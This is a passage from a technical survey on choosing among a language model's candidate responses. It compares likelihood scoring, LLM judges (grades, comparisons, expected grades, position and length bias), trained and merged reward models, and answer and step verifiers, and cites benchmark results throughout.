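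The OpenAssistant reward model had the highest agreement with GPT-4 in most cases, which supports using it for the main results. LLaMA2-chat came second. S also did well, and the version with good and bad examples came close to LLaMA2-chat. The base model's probability for each response, with the demonstrations in the prompt but nothing subtracted, agreed with GPT-4 much less.

This makes LLaMA2-chat look much better than it does in the main results. It scored responses at least as well as S in most cases, but in RM-BoN it had worse responses to choose from. The main results don't include a test that generates responses with demonstrations and lets LLaMA2-chat choose among them, but the ranking test suggests this would have done about as well as ICDPO.

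In this test, LLaMA2-chat and the base model both ranked candidates by plain likelihood, but only LLaMA2-chat did well. One difference is that the base model had generated the candidates. Sampling already favours responses to which the generator assigns high probability, so ranking them by the same probabilities adds little information, while a second model's probabilities can add some. LLaMA2-chat also had preference training, and the test doesn't show which difference mattered more.

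With 200 prompts, a mean reciprocal rank is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, a tenth of the range between random and perfect. GPT-4's ranking is also only one model's judgment. Because the demonstrations came from LLaMA2-chat, the candidates probably resembled its style more than RM-BoN's candidates did, so it may rank a bare base model's responses less reliably.

### Why the chat model does not simply answer

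LLaMA2-chat scored 83.57 on HH-RLHF when it wrote the responses itself, while the best score any base model reached with LLaMA2-chat as the scorer was 3.32. On SyntheticGPT, the scores were 120.31 and 88.00. Anyone who can run LLaMA2-chat as a scorer can also have it write the response, which takes less computation than having a generator of the same size write several candidates and then scoring them all.

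Other ways of using LLaMA2-chat did better than scoring, but none matched the model itself. Fine-tuning the base models on its responses gave 34.73, 57.59 and 63.43 on HH-RLHF, close to what demonstrations gave with LLaMA-2 and Mistral. The strongest version of ICDPO, with examples chosen to resemble each prompt, reached 73.59 with Mistral. For a general assistant, these experiments give no reason to use RM-BoN instead of LLaMA2-chat itself. Song and colleagues wanted to give every method access to the same chat model and see which made the best use of it, not to recommend RM-BoN.

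Speed can be a reason to have a large chat model score a much smaller model's responses rather than write its own. The large model reads a finished response in a single pass, so it might check several short responses sooner than it could write one. The user still receives the small model's response, so this only makes sense if the small model often produces a good answer and the hard part is recognising it.

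Another reason is that the generator may have knowledge or a style that the scorer lacks. A company might have trained a model on its own manuals, or a publisher might have one that writes in its house style. With selection, that generator still writes every word of the output. But scoring by likelihood penalises details and phrasing to which an outside chat model gives low probability, such as a part number from the company's manuals. A judge or a reward model that scores a stated quality should be safer here.

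The case for not letting the helper write the answer is strongest when the helper is the weaker model, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, a small chat model called Pilot-3B instead writes the opening of the response, and a large base model writes the rest. The large model takes over once the draft is predictable enough, which by default means that the probabilities it assigns to six tokens have a geometric mean of at least 0.8.

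With this arrangement, Llama-3-70B scored 82.18% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as it did without help. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, rose from 54.27% to 56.10%. On HH-RLHF it won 96.48% of comparisons, against 60.35% for the base model and 62.70% for best-of-N, so it evidently picked up Pilot-3B's style of response.

The same paper also reports an opposite case. Gemma-2-2B alone scored 33.59% on GSM8K, and 39.12% with Pilot-3B writing its openings, but Pilot-3B alone scored 77.26%, so an operator who wanted correct answers would have done better to let Pilot-3B write the whole response. The chat model was also the stronger one in Song and colleagues' tests of RM-BoN, because the tests measured helpfulness and harmlessness, which Meta had trained it for.

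### Other generators and other likelihood scores

The main results for RM-BoN and RM-Aug come from three generators from 2023 and one scorer of the same size. In the 2024 version, Song and colleagues say they lacked the hardware for models above 7 billion parameters. The 2025 version tests ICDPO with other base models, including LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. It adds RM-BoN results for only two more models, Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which process text differently from most language models. ICDPO did better than RM-BoN on these too, even with the same fixed demonstrations for every prompt. None of these tests used a chat model much stronger than LLaMA2-chat as the scorer.

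The number of candidates is also an open question, because RM-BoN may have had as few as three. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, notes that the candidates in many text generation systems often differ by only a word or two, which leaves a scorer little to choose between. It suggests changing the sampling settings or drawing candidates from several models. Either could help RM-BoN, whose candidates in these tests all came from one small base model.

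Later work on related scores gives mixed results. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared ranking by log-probability with a reward learned from expert solutions to reasoning problems. It used 2 to 16 candidates from a fine-tuned generator. The learned reward was strongest with few candidates. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, improved as the number of candidates grew, and weighting the votes by the learned reward worked best overall. Log-probability was not the best method at either end of the range.

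*REAR* (2026) reports better results for scores of this kind. It uses the generator's own log-probabilities, without additional training, to score how well a response matches a user's preferences. In best-of-N selection, this score beat an external reward model on three of four tasks. Results varied little when the method's adjustable parameter, λ, was between 3 and 50, so careful tuning doesn't explain the gains. The score comes from decomposing a reward, so it differs from the generator's raw likelihood, which did badly in Song and colleagues' ranking test.

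## Asking a chat model for a grade or a comparison

An operator can prompt a chat model to act as a judge instead of reading off its probabilities. The prompt states the criteria in plain words, the model writes a grade or a choice, and a few lines of code extract it from the reply.

### Grades, comparisons and lists

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, gives sample prompts for judges. The grading prompt tells the model it is an expert evaluator and asks for a step-by-step analysis of a single response, then an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The comparison prompt shows two responses, labelled A and B, and asks which is better. An operator can also include a reference answer, which helps with factual questions the judge may not be able to answer itself.

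The judge can choose among more than two candidates in several ways. It can grade each one separately. It can compare them in a knockout, where the winner of each comparison goes on to the next round. It can compare every pair, and the candidate with the most wins is chosen. It can also read all the candidates in one prompt and name the best. For 16 candidates, each method needs the following number of calls to the judge.

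| Format | Calls | Calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| One grade per response | 16 | not applicable |
| Knockout | 15 | 30 |
| All pairs, N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 240 |
| One list | 1 | not applicable |

A knockout takes few comparisons, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best candidate. If the judge picks the better of two responses 80% of the time, the best of 16 candidates survives all four rounds only 41% of the time. When the judge compares all pairs, the best candidate wins 12 of its 15 comparisons on average, and a single mistake doesn't eliminate it.

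The best format depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested several formats on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The judge has to identify the better of two responses. GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time with comparisons and 88.0% with separate grades. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with grades, at 79.3% against 74.2% with comparisons. Comparing two long texts in one prompt is probably harder for a model than grading one.

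GPT-4o also did well when ranking lists of responses. On MT-Bench, which has six responses per prompt, its rankings agreed with human preferences on 86.8% of pairs. Agreement fell to 83.7% when the prompt asked it to write out every pairwise comparison before the ranking. Asking a strong judge for the ranking directly is therefore a good way to save computation. However, this was the list format most affected by the order of the candidates, and six responses are far fewer than 16.

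### The expected grade

A judge that writes "8" has usually also given some probability to 7 and 9. The expected grade uses these probabilities, weighting each possible grade k by the probability of its token:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} k \, P(k \mid \text{instructions}, x, y)$$

Suppose a judge grades two responses on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Response | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely grade | Expected grade |
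|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.9 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 8 | 8.3 |

A and B have the same most likely grade, so software that ranks by that grade has to pick one at random. Ranking by expected grade puts B ahead because the judge gave B a higher probability of a 9.

Wang and colleagues found that the expected grade, or the equivalent average for comparisons, was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 tests. When the models graded each response separately and wrote no reasoning, using the expected grade raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Ties account for most of the difference. Llama's most likely grades tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected grade was higher for the right response 69% of the time.

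A finer scale had much less effect. With grades from 1 to 99, Llama's most likely grades still tied on 24% of pairs and GPT-4o's on 20%, and neither model became more accurate.

Asking the judge to reason first can remove the information that makes the expected grade useful. Once the judge has written that a response is good but misses one point, it may give nearly all the probability to a single grade. For both GPT-4o and Llama, the grades were more concentrated after reasoning. Averaged over four judges, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points for expected grades, but by only 1.4 points for the most likely grades. Small judges still needed to reason when asked only to name the better response.

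The expected grade requires probabilities only for a token that the judge generates, so Song and colleagues could have computed it through the GPT-3.5-turbo interface, even though they couldn't use that interface for likelihood scores.

### Ties among good candidates

Ties are more common in best-of-N than in most tests of judges, because the candidates are similar. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave two responses to the same prompt the same grade 67% of the time. The reference labels tied on only 16% of pairs, so most of GPT-5's ties were between responses of different quality.

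One way to reduce ties is to average several grades for each response. On 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five grades cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging must have resolved many of the ties in favour of the wrong response. An adaptive version, which collected more grades only when the top candidates were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

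Asking for a comparison pushes the judge to choose more directly than asking for separate grades. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 tied 60% of the time when it graded responses separately and 4% when it compared them. Landesberg measures the benefit as recovery, which is how much of the possible gain over random choice the judge achieves. If random choice gives an average quality of 0.70, perfect choice 0.80 and the judge's choice 0.73, recovery is 30%. Comparisons raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both figures.

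The advantage of comparisons disappeared when Landesberg compared all pairs among four candidates. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% with grades and 12% with comparisons on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 80% with grades and 69% with comparisons on 40 prompts, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's grades had recovered only 21% in the main test, so the absolute figures depend on the prompts and labels. The results still show that success on isolated pairs doesn't guarantee a better choice among four candidates.

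Some ties are correct. Malik and colleagues include questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good scorer should score every right answer above every wrong one, but no right answer much higher than another. If the user receives only one response, choosing at random between two equally good candidates does no harm.

### Judges trained to reason

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write an assessment and then a score, whereas an ordinary judge has not been trained for this task. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it can give a different assessment each time it runs, so averaging the scores from several runs can reduce the effect of one bad assessment.

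In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called DeepSeek-GRM from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given a prompt and any number of responses, it writes principles for judging them that depend on the prompt, such as accuracy or clarity. It then criticises each response by these principles and grades it from 1 to 10.

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM in two stages. In the first, it learned the format by imitating assessments sampled from existing models. They kept only assessments that gave the best response the highest grade, and discarded prompts on which every sample was right. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each new assessment earned +1 if the best response received strictly the highest grade and −1 if not. A tie for first place therefore earned −1, which ought to discourage the lenient grading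 that makes ordinary judges hard to use.

At selection time, the software runs the model k times, shuffling the responses before each run, and adds up each response's grades. Averaging them would give the same ranking. If response A gets 8, 7 and 8 over three runs and response B gets 8, 8 and 9, they tie on the first run, but B wins by 25 to 23 overall. With 32 runs, the total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, so ties become rare.

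Liu and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether an assessment is correct, and counted only the half of the assessments with the highest predictions. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of benchmark results.

| Scorer | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based judge, comparable training data | 67.0 | 67.6 | not given |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
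| DeepSeek-GRM with filtering | not applicable | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the first eight samples. Comparing against a single sample also overstates the benefit of averaging, because one run that always took the most probable token scored 69.9. Averaging 32 unfiltered samples scored only 1.1 points higher than that. Filtering raised the score further and brought the 27-billion-parameter model above the 71.3 that GPT-4o scored as a judge.

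Writing principles before grading helped DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained to do it, but not GPT-4o. Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM's single-run score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. GPT-4o did improve when Liu and colleagues gave it principles that had already led to correct grades.

On questions with checkable answers, an ordinary reward model trained on comparable data scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 even with filtering. A model can write a critique of a proof and still miss a wrong step. These scores come from ready-made sets of responses, so they don't directly show how much DeepSeek-GRM would improve best-of-N.

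### The order of the candidates

Many judges change their choice when the two responses swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with every pair in both orders, and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger models and models that reason before answering had smaller gaps, but the bias remained. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap below 5 points (3.8).

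A model's average preference for one position can be small even when swapping the order reverses many of its verdicts, because errors towards the first position cancel errors towards the second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall preference for either position across 29 questions, yet order had a significant effect on 24 of them.

The direction of the bias also varies with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of those 29 questions. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order, and on 273 of them it chose the second summary both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of them and the first both times on one. An operator therefore can't rely on one fixed correction per judge across tasks.

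The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order. If the verdicts conflict, the operator can record a tie or, better, average the probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 65%, which favours A. In one test by Wang and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B could also answer that the responses were equal, averaging before deciding raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

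Conflicting verdicts from the two orders can still be useful, because the judge may have seen the relevant difference. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original machine learning study design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, but when it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time. Discarding every pair with conflicting verdicts would lose this information.

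Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a judge's internal activations, during the first call, whether swapping the responses would change the verdict. The classifiers beat a baseline without activations on all four judges, so an operator might reserve the second call for pairs whose verdict is likely to change. This requires that the operator can read the judge's activations. Grading each response in a separate prompt avoids order bias. For lists, shuffling the candidates and asking several times spreads the bias across them but takes more calls.

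### Length, style and the judge's own text

A judge may favour a long response because it looks thorough. *Reliability without Validity* measures this as the correlation between the responses' difference in length and the judge's verdict. But a longer response sometimes answers the question better, so the correlation can't separate bias from a justified preference.

The operator can tell the judge to ignore length, or can adjust the scores afterwards. Landesberg adjusted the grades of five judges by fitting them to reference labels with response length as an extra input. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but agreement with the labels about which of two responses was better fell by 3.7. Length broke many ties, which helped the final choice slightly, but it often favoured the worse response. This kind of correction needs labels from the operator's own task, and its benefit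 may still be small.

Style can also distract a judge from errors. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) inspected more than 100 revisions that generators made in response to judges' critiques. Some critiques praised incorrect responses for being easy to follow, and others demanded trivial changes to responses that were already correct, which sometimes made them wrong. An explicit checklist of facts or requirements gives the judge less room to reward presentation, but it can't make the judge recognise an error it doesn't understand.

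Judges may also favour their own text or text that resembles it. In ordinary best-of-N, this can favour the candidate closest to the judge's style, but not one generator over another, because all the candidates come from the same model. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different developer or to average over several judges. Neither fully solves the problem, because models from different developers can have the same biases.

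This kind of preference is hard to measure when the reference labels also come from a model. In *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the reference labels came from GPT-4's grades, and GPT-4o ranked first among 19 scorers. GPT-4's labels were reasonable, since they agreed with human choices on 75% to 78% of sampled pairs, but part of GPT-4o's lead may come from its similarity to GPT-4.

### How well judges choose among several candidates

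The JETTS benchmark, introduced by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, tests judges on selection itself. Eight generators of 6.7 to 72 billion parameters responded to mathematics problems, programming tasks and general instructions. Each prompt had ten candidates, one greedy response (generated by always taking the most probable token) and nine sampled at temperature 1. Ten judge models of 7 to 70 billion parameters then chose among them, in most cases by comparing all 45 pairs.

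The score, called normalised helpfulness, is

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

where the three values of p are the average performance of the judge's choices, the greedy responses and the best available choices. If the greedy responses are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would reach 80% and the actual judge reaches 64%, then h is 0.2. A negative score means that returning the greedy response without any selection would have been better.

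| Scorer | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best trained reward model | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Its lead over the reward models is also less impressive because the largest of them had only 27 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the small Skywork-Critic was only about 4 percentage points behind the large one, but here it produced less than a quarter as much improvement. Zhou and colleagues think this is because RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often find the better one by its style.

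Judges helped most on general instructions and somewhat on mathematics, but they usually made code worse. The gains on general instructions held on AlpacaEval after correction for length, so the judges weren't simply picking long responses. On mathematics problems with a single final answer, no judge reliably beat majority voting, which needs no judge, and judges much smaller than the generator made results worse on average.

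Comparisons worked better than grades from 1 to 5 on seven of the eight datasets. The grades were too lenient, and some judges gave all ten responses the same high mark. Performance could then range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on how the ties happened to break.

The judges also tried to select partial responses line by line, as RM-Aug does with blocks. The prompt warned them that the response might be unfinished, but the warning didn't replace training on unfinished text. The best judge scored 0.138, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to evaluate individual steps scored 0.195.

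These judges date from 2024. Landesberg tested more recent chat models on 500 prompts with four candidates each, using grades only.

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

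The correlation over all responses is always higher than the correlation within a prompt because it also includes agreement about which prompts generally get good answers. Only the correlation within a prompt is relevant to selection, since a judge can correctly score answers to easy questions as usually better than answers to hard ones and still fail to pick the best of four answers to the same question.

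Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the four candidates for each prompt, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth. Llama-3.3-70B may have done poorly as a judge partly because it preferred its own text, or it may just be a weaker judge than the others. In a separate trial where one generator wrote all four candidates, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2%. That trial had just 24 prompts, but it is the closest to how people normally use best-of-N.

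Accuracy also falls as the number of alternatives grows. On helpfulness in RMB, GPT-4o chose the better of two responses 81.5% of the time, but ranked the best response above all the others in a list only 63.9% of the time. Each list had at least two other responses. Two independent comparisons at 81.5% accuracy would both be correct 66% of the time, so compounding errors can explain most of the drop. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar decline for judges of research agents, which search for evidence and use tools. The judges had to pick a verified run from among four to seven alternatives with errors, and their accuracy dropped most when they had to follow the agents' long sequences of actions.

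### When a verdict is the better score

A verdict has the clearest advantage over likelihood when the operator can state what makes a response good. For example, a judge can check whether a reply follows a company's refund policy pasted into the prompt, whereas naming a criterion barely changed GPTScore's agreement with human ratings.

Verdicts are also the practical option when a service doesn't return probabilities for existing text. If it does return probabilities for the tokens it generates, the expected grade is usually the best starting point, especially with a small judge. If it returns no probabilities at all, the operator must choose between coarse grades, repeated grades and comparisons, ideally after testing them on candidates from the real generator.

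The compute required depends more on the format than on the choice between a verdict and a likelihood. Without reasoning, getting an expected grade for one response requires reading a prompt and generating a single token, which is little more work than computing a likelihood. Reasoning makes each call much longer. In one of Landesberg's tests on 300 prompts, reasoning increased the judge's output from 6 tokens to 287 and lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%. Comparing all pairs also multiplies the number of calls.

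A weak chat model may be of little use as a judge. Llama2-70B-chat, a larger relative of the scorer in RM-BoN, picked the best response in only 28.9% of RMB's helpfulness lists, while a random guess among three responses would be right a third of the time. But LLaMA2-7B-chat's likelihoods agreed fairly well with GPT-4 in Song and colleagues' ranking test. The two tests used different candidates and labels, so they don't prove that likelihood is the better score for such a model, but an operator with an older or smaller chat model should test both its judgments and its likelihoods.

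## Reward models trained for the purpose or for a domain

A chat model that does poorly as a judge can score responses much better after it is trained for that task. On RMB's lists of helpful responses, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, put the best response above all the others only 36.5% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model built on a Llama model of the same size and generation, did so 62.7% of the time, close to the 64.8% of the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. On harmlessness, the reward model scored 60.3%, compared with 26.7% for the prompted 8-billion-parameter model and 55.8% for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

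### From next tokens to one number

A language model computes a list of numbers at each token of the prompt and response it reads. In LLaMA-2-7B the list has 4,096 entries, and the final layer converts it into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. In a reward model, a single-output layer replaces this final layer. It takes the list at the end of the response, multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results.

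Training then adjusts these weights and the rest of the network to fit pairs of responses, using the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each response has a strength of e^r, where r is its score, and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength:

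$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and a labeller prefers an answer that gives times for soft and hard yolks over "until it is done". The table shows what happens to this pair during training.

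| Stage | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Probability that chosen wins | Loss | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Later | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| End | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which is 1 minus the probability. It sets how strongly each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect, so the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks incorrectly or by a narrow margin.

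The resulting score has some advantages over scores from untrained scorers. The model learns it from comparisons of finished responses, so a correct but unusual detail doesn't lower it merely by being hard to predict. Computing it takes one forward pass and no reference model. Because the score can be any number, exact ties are much rarer than with a judge's whole-number grades.

A reward model trained for the purpose needs preference data and its own training run. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their experiments, mainly on two collections. The Tülu mix has 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o chose the better response, and the Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Training on only part of either collection gave worse results. A model trained on the Tülu mix learns GPT-4o's preferences, including any that people don't share.

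A chat model is a better starting point than a base model for training a reward model. With the same training data, reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base averaged 64.9 on RewardBench 2, while those trained from the Instruct version averaged 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 68.2 and 73.3.

### Specialising by data or by merging

The simplest way to specialise a reward model is to train it on preference data from the domain. Malik and colleagues' results show how much the data can matter. All three reward models below began as Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tülu whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

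| Preference data | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Average over six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 74.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork mix | 62.9 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 88.9 | 57.9 | 68.2 |

The Focus part tests whether a scorer can find the response that addresses the user's request. The choice of training data changed factuality scores by 11 points and focus scores by 22, but the starting model mattered more in mathematics. Reward models trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6 in that subject with both data collections.

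Preference data for a specialised field are expensive, because experts have to make the comparisons. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, avoided this by combining a general reward model with a published language model that already knew the field. They took a weighted average of the two models' parameters θ:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\, \theta_{\text{domain}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_{\text{reward}}$$

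With λ = 0.35, a parameter that is 0.30 in the domain model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.17. The layer that outputs the score comes unchanged from the reward model, because the domain model has no such layer. Both models must be trained from the same pretrained model, since otherwise parameters in the same position may have unrelated functions.

Lin and colleagues merged a reward model based on LLaMA-2-7B with two mathematics models, MetaMath-7B and MAmmoTH-7B. They had LLaMA-2-7B-chat write 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem and used the merged models to choose the best one. They repeated the test with a reward model and a mathematics model that both came from Mistral.

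| Scorer | Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs | Correct on GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model, LLaMA-2 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
| Merged with MetaMath | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| General reward model, Mistral | 55.0 | 44.2 |
| Merged with MAmmoTH2-Plus | 85.0 | 46.6 |

Merging improved selection every time without new training. But the gains were far larger on pairs than in selection, most obviously with Mistral, which gained 30 points on pairs and 2.4 points on GSM8K. MAmmoTH also clearly beat MetaMath on pairs but did not beat it in selection.

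On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, merging the reward model with a code model left best-of-16 at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how few tasks had a correct program among the 16 candidates. Merging also slightly lowered accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, from 47.6% to 44.5% with MetaMath.

The operator needs a small set of labelled examples from the domain to choose λ, and Lin and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. They also tried training the general reward model directly on such a set, but this gave 35.2% on GSM8K, no better than before. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models in mathematics and programming, so it's unclear whether merging would help in medicine or law.

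### Verifiers of answers and of steps

When problems have known correct answers, developers can label solutions without collecting preferences. They label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. They then train a verifier, also called an outcome reward model, to predict from a solution's text the probability q that it is correct. The loss is −log q for a correct solution and −log(1 − q) for an incorrect one. On a new problem, the operator scores the candidates with the verifier and returns the one with the highest q.

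Verifier training gives the score a fixed meaning, which Bradley-Terry training does not. A score of 0.8 from a well-trained verifier should mean that a solution has an 80% chance of being right, whatever the problem, so a developer could also use the scores to pick solutions from a pool that covers many problems.

A verifier trained on final answers gets no information about where a solution went wrong. It also learns to give a high score to a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A process reward model scores every step instead, but its labels are expensive. For PRM800K, the best-known collection, people judged each solution step by step and stopped at the first error. A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer.

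To choose among complete solutions, the operator has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. If three steps score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, the minimum is 0.40, the product is 0.34 and the last score is 0.90. The low second score pulls down both the minimum and the product, which wrongly penalises the solution if the third step corrects the error. Newer reasoning models often make such corrections.

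Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a process reward model that allows for corrections. For each step t it estimates two probabilities. The break probability α_t is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability β_t is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

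$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

For example, suppose a solution starts well, makes a probable slip in the second step and corrects it in the third.

| Step | Break probability | Repair probability | Probability that the reasoning is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The formula also helps when step labels are scarce. The last probability depends on the estimates for every earlier step, so a label for the correctness of the whole solution trains all of those estimates. Gan and colleagues used 20% of PRM800K, and for each solution with step labels they added about three with only an outcome label.

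Their model, with 4 billion parameters by default, beat the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a beam search and by 2.1% when supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. They also report consistent gains in choosing among complete responses. Part of the lead may come from their use of Qwen3, a newer model family, as the base.

### Accuracy on pairs and the choice of one response

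Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a scorer that ranks every pair of responses correctly is ideal for best-of-N, because the candidate it scores highest is the best of the N. This holds even if the scores are very close together, for example if responses with true qualities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 score 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502.

The same scorer could be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, make responses with above-average scores more probable, but the change is tiny if all the scores are almost equal. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so it is ten times as long when the variance is a thousand times smaller.

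One test of this used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with the reward model ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. Shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order gave a perfectly accurate scorer with low variance. Training on these scores improved the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses.

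Real scorers get some pairs wrong, and their accuracy on pairs then doesn't determine how well they select. For example, four candidates form six pairs. A scorer that swaps the best two and ranks the rest correctly gets five pairs right but returns the second-best response. Another puts the best response first but reverses the other three, so it returns the best response with only three pairs right. Accuracy on pairs counts every comparison between poor candidates, but those comparisons don't affect best-of-N selection if a good candidate scores higher.

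In RMB's harmlessness tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate on pairs, at 76.4% and 75.9%. But the reward model was better at ranking the best response above every other response in a list, succeeding 60.3% of the time compared with Claude's 51.8%.

The source of the pairs also matters. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of the responses came from Pythia-2.8B itself. The rest were other models' responses, taken from UltraFeedback.

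| Responses in the training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| All from UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| Half from each | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| All from Pythia | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first of these scorers ranks highest on ready-made pairs, although it is the least accurate on the responses that best-of-N with Pythia would produce.

### How well benchmark scores predict selection

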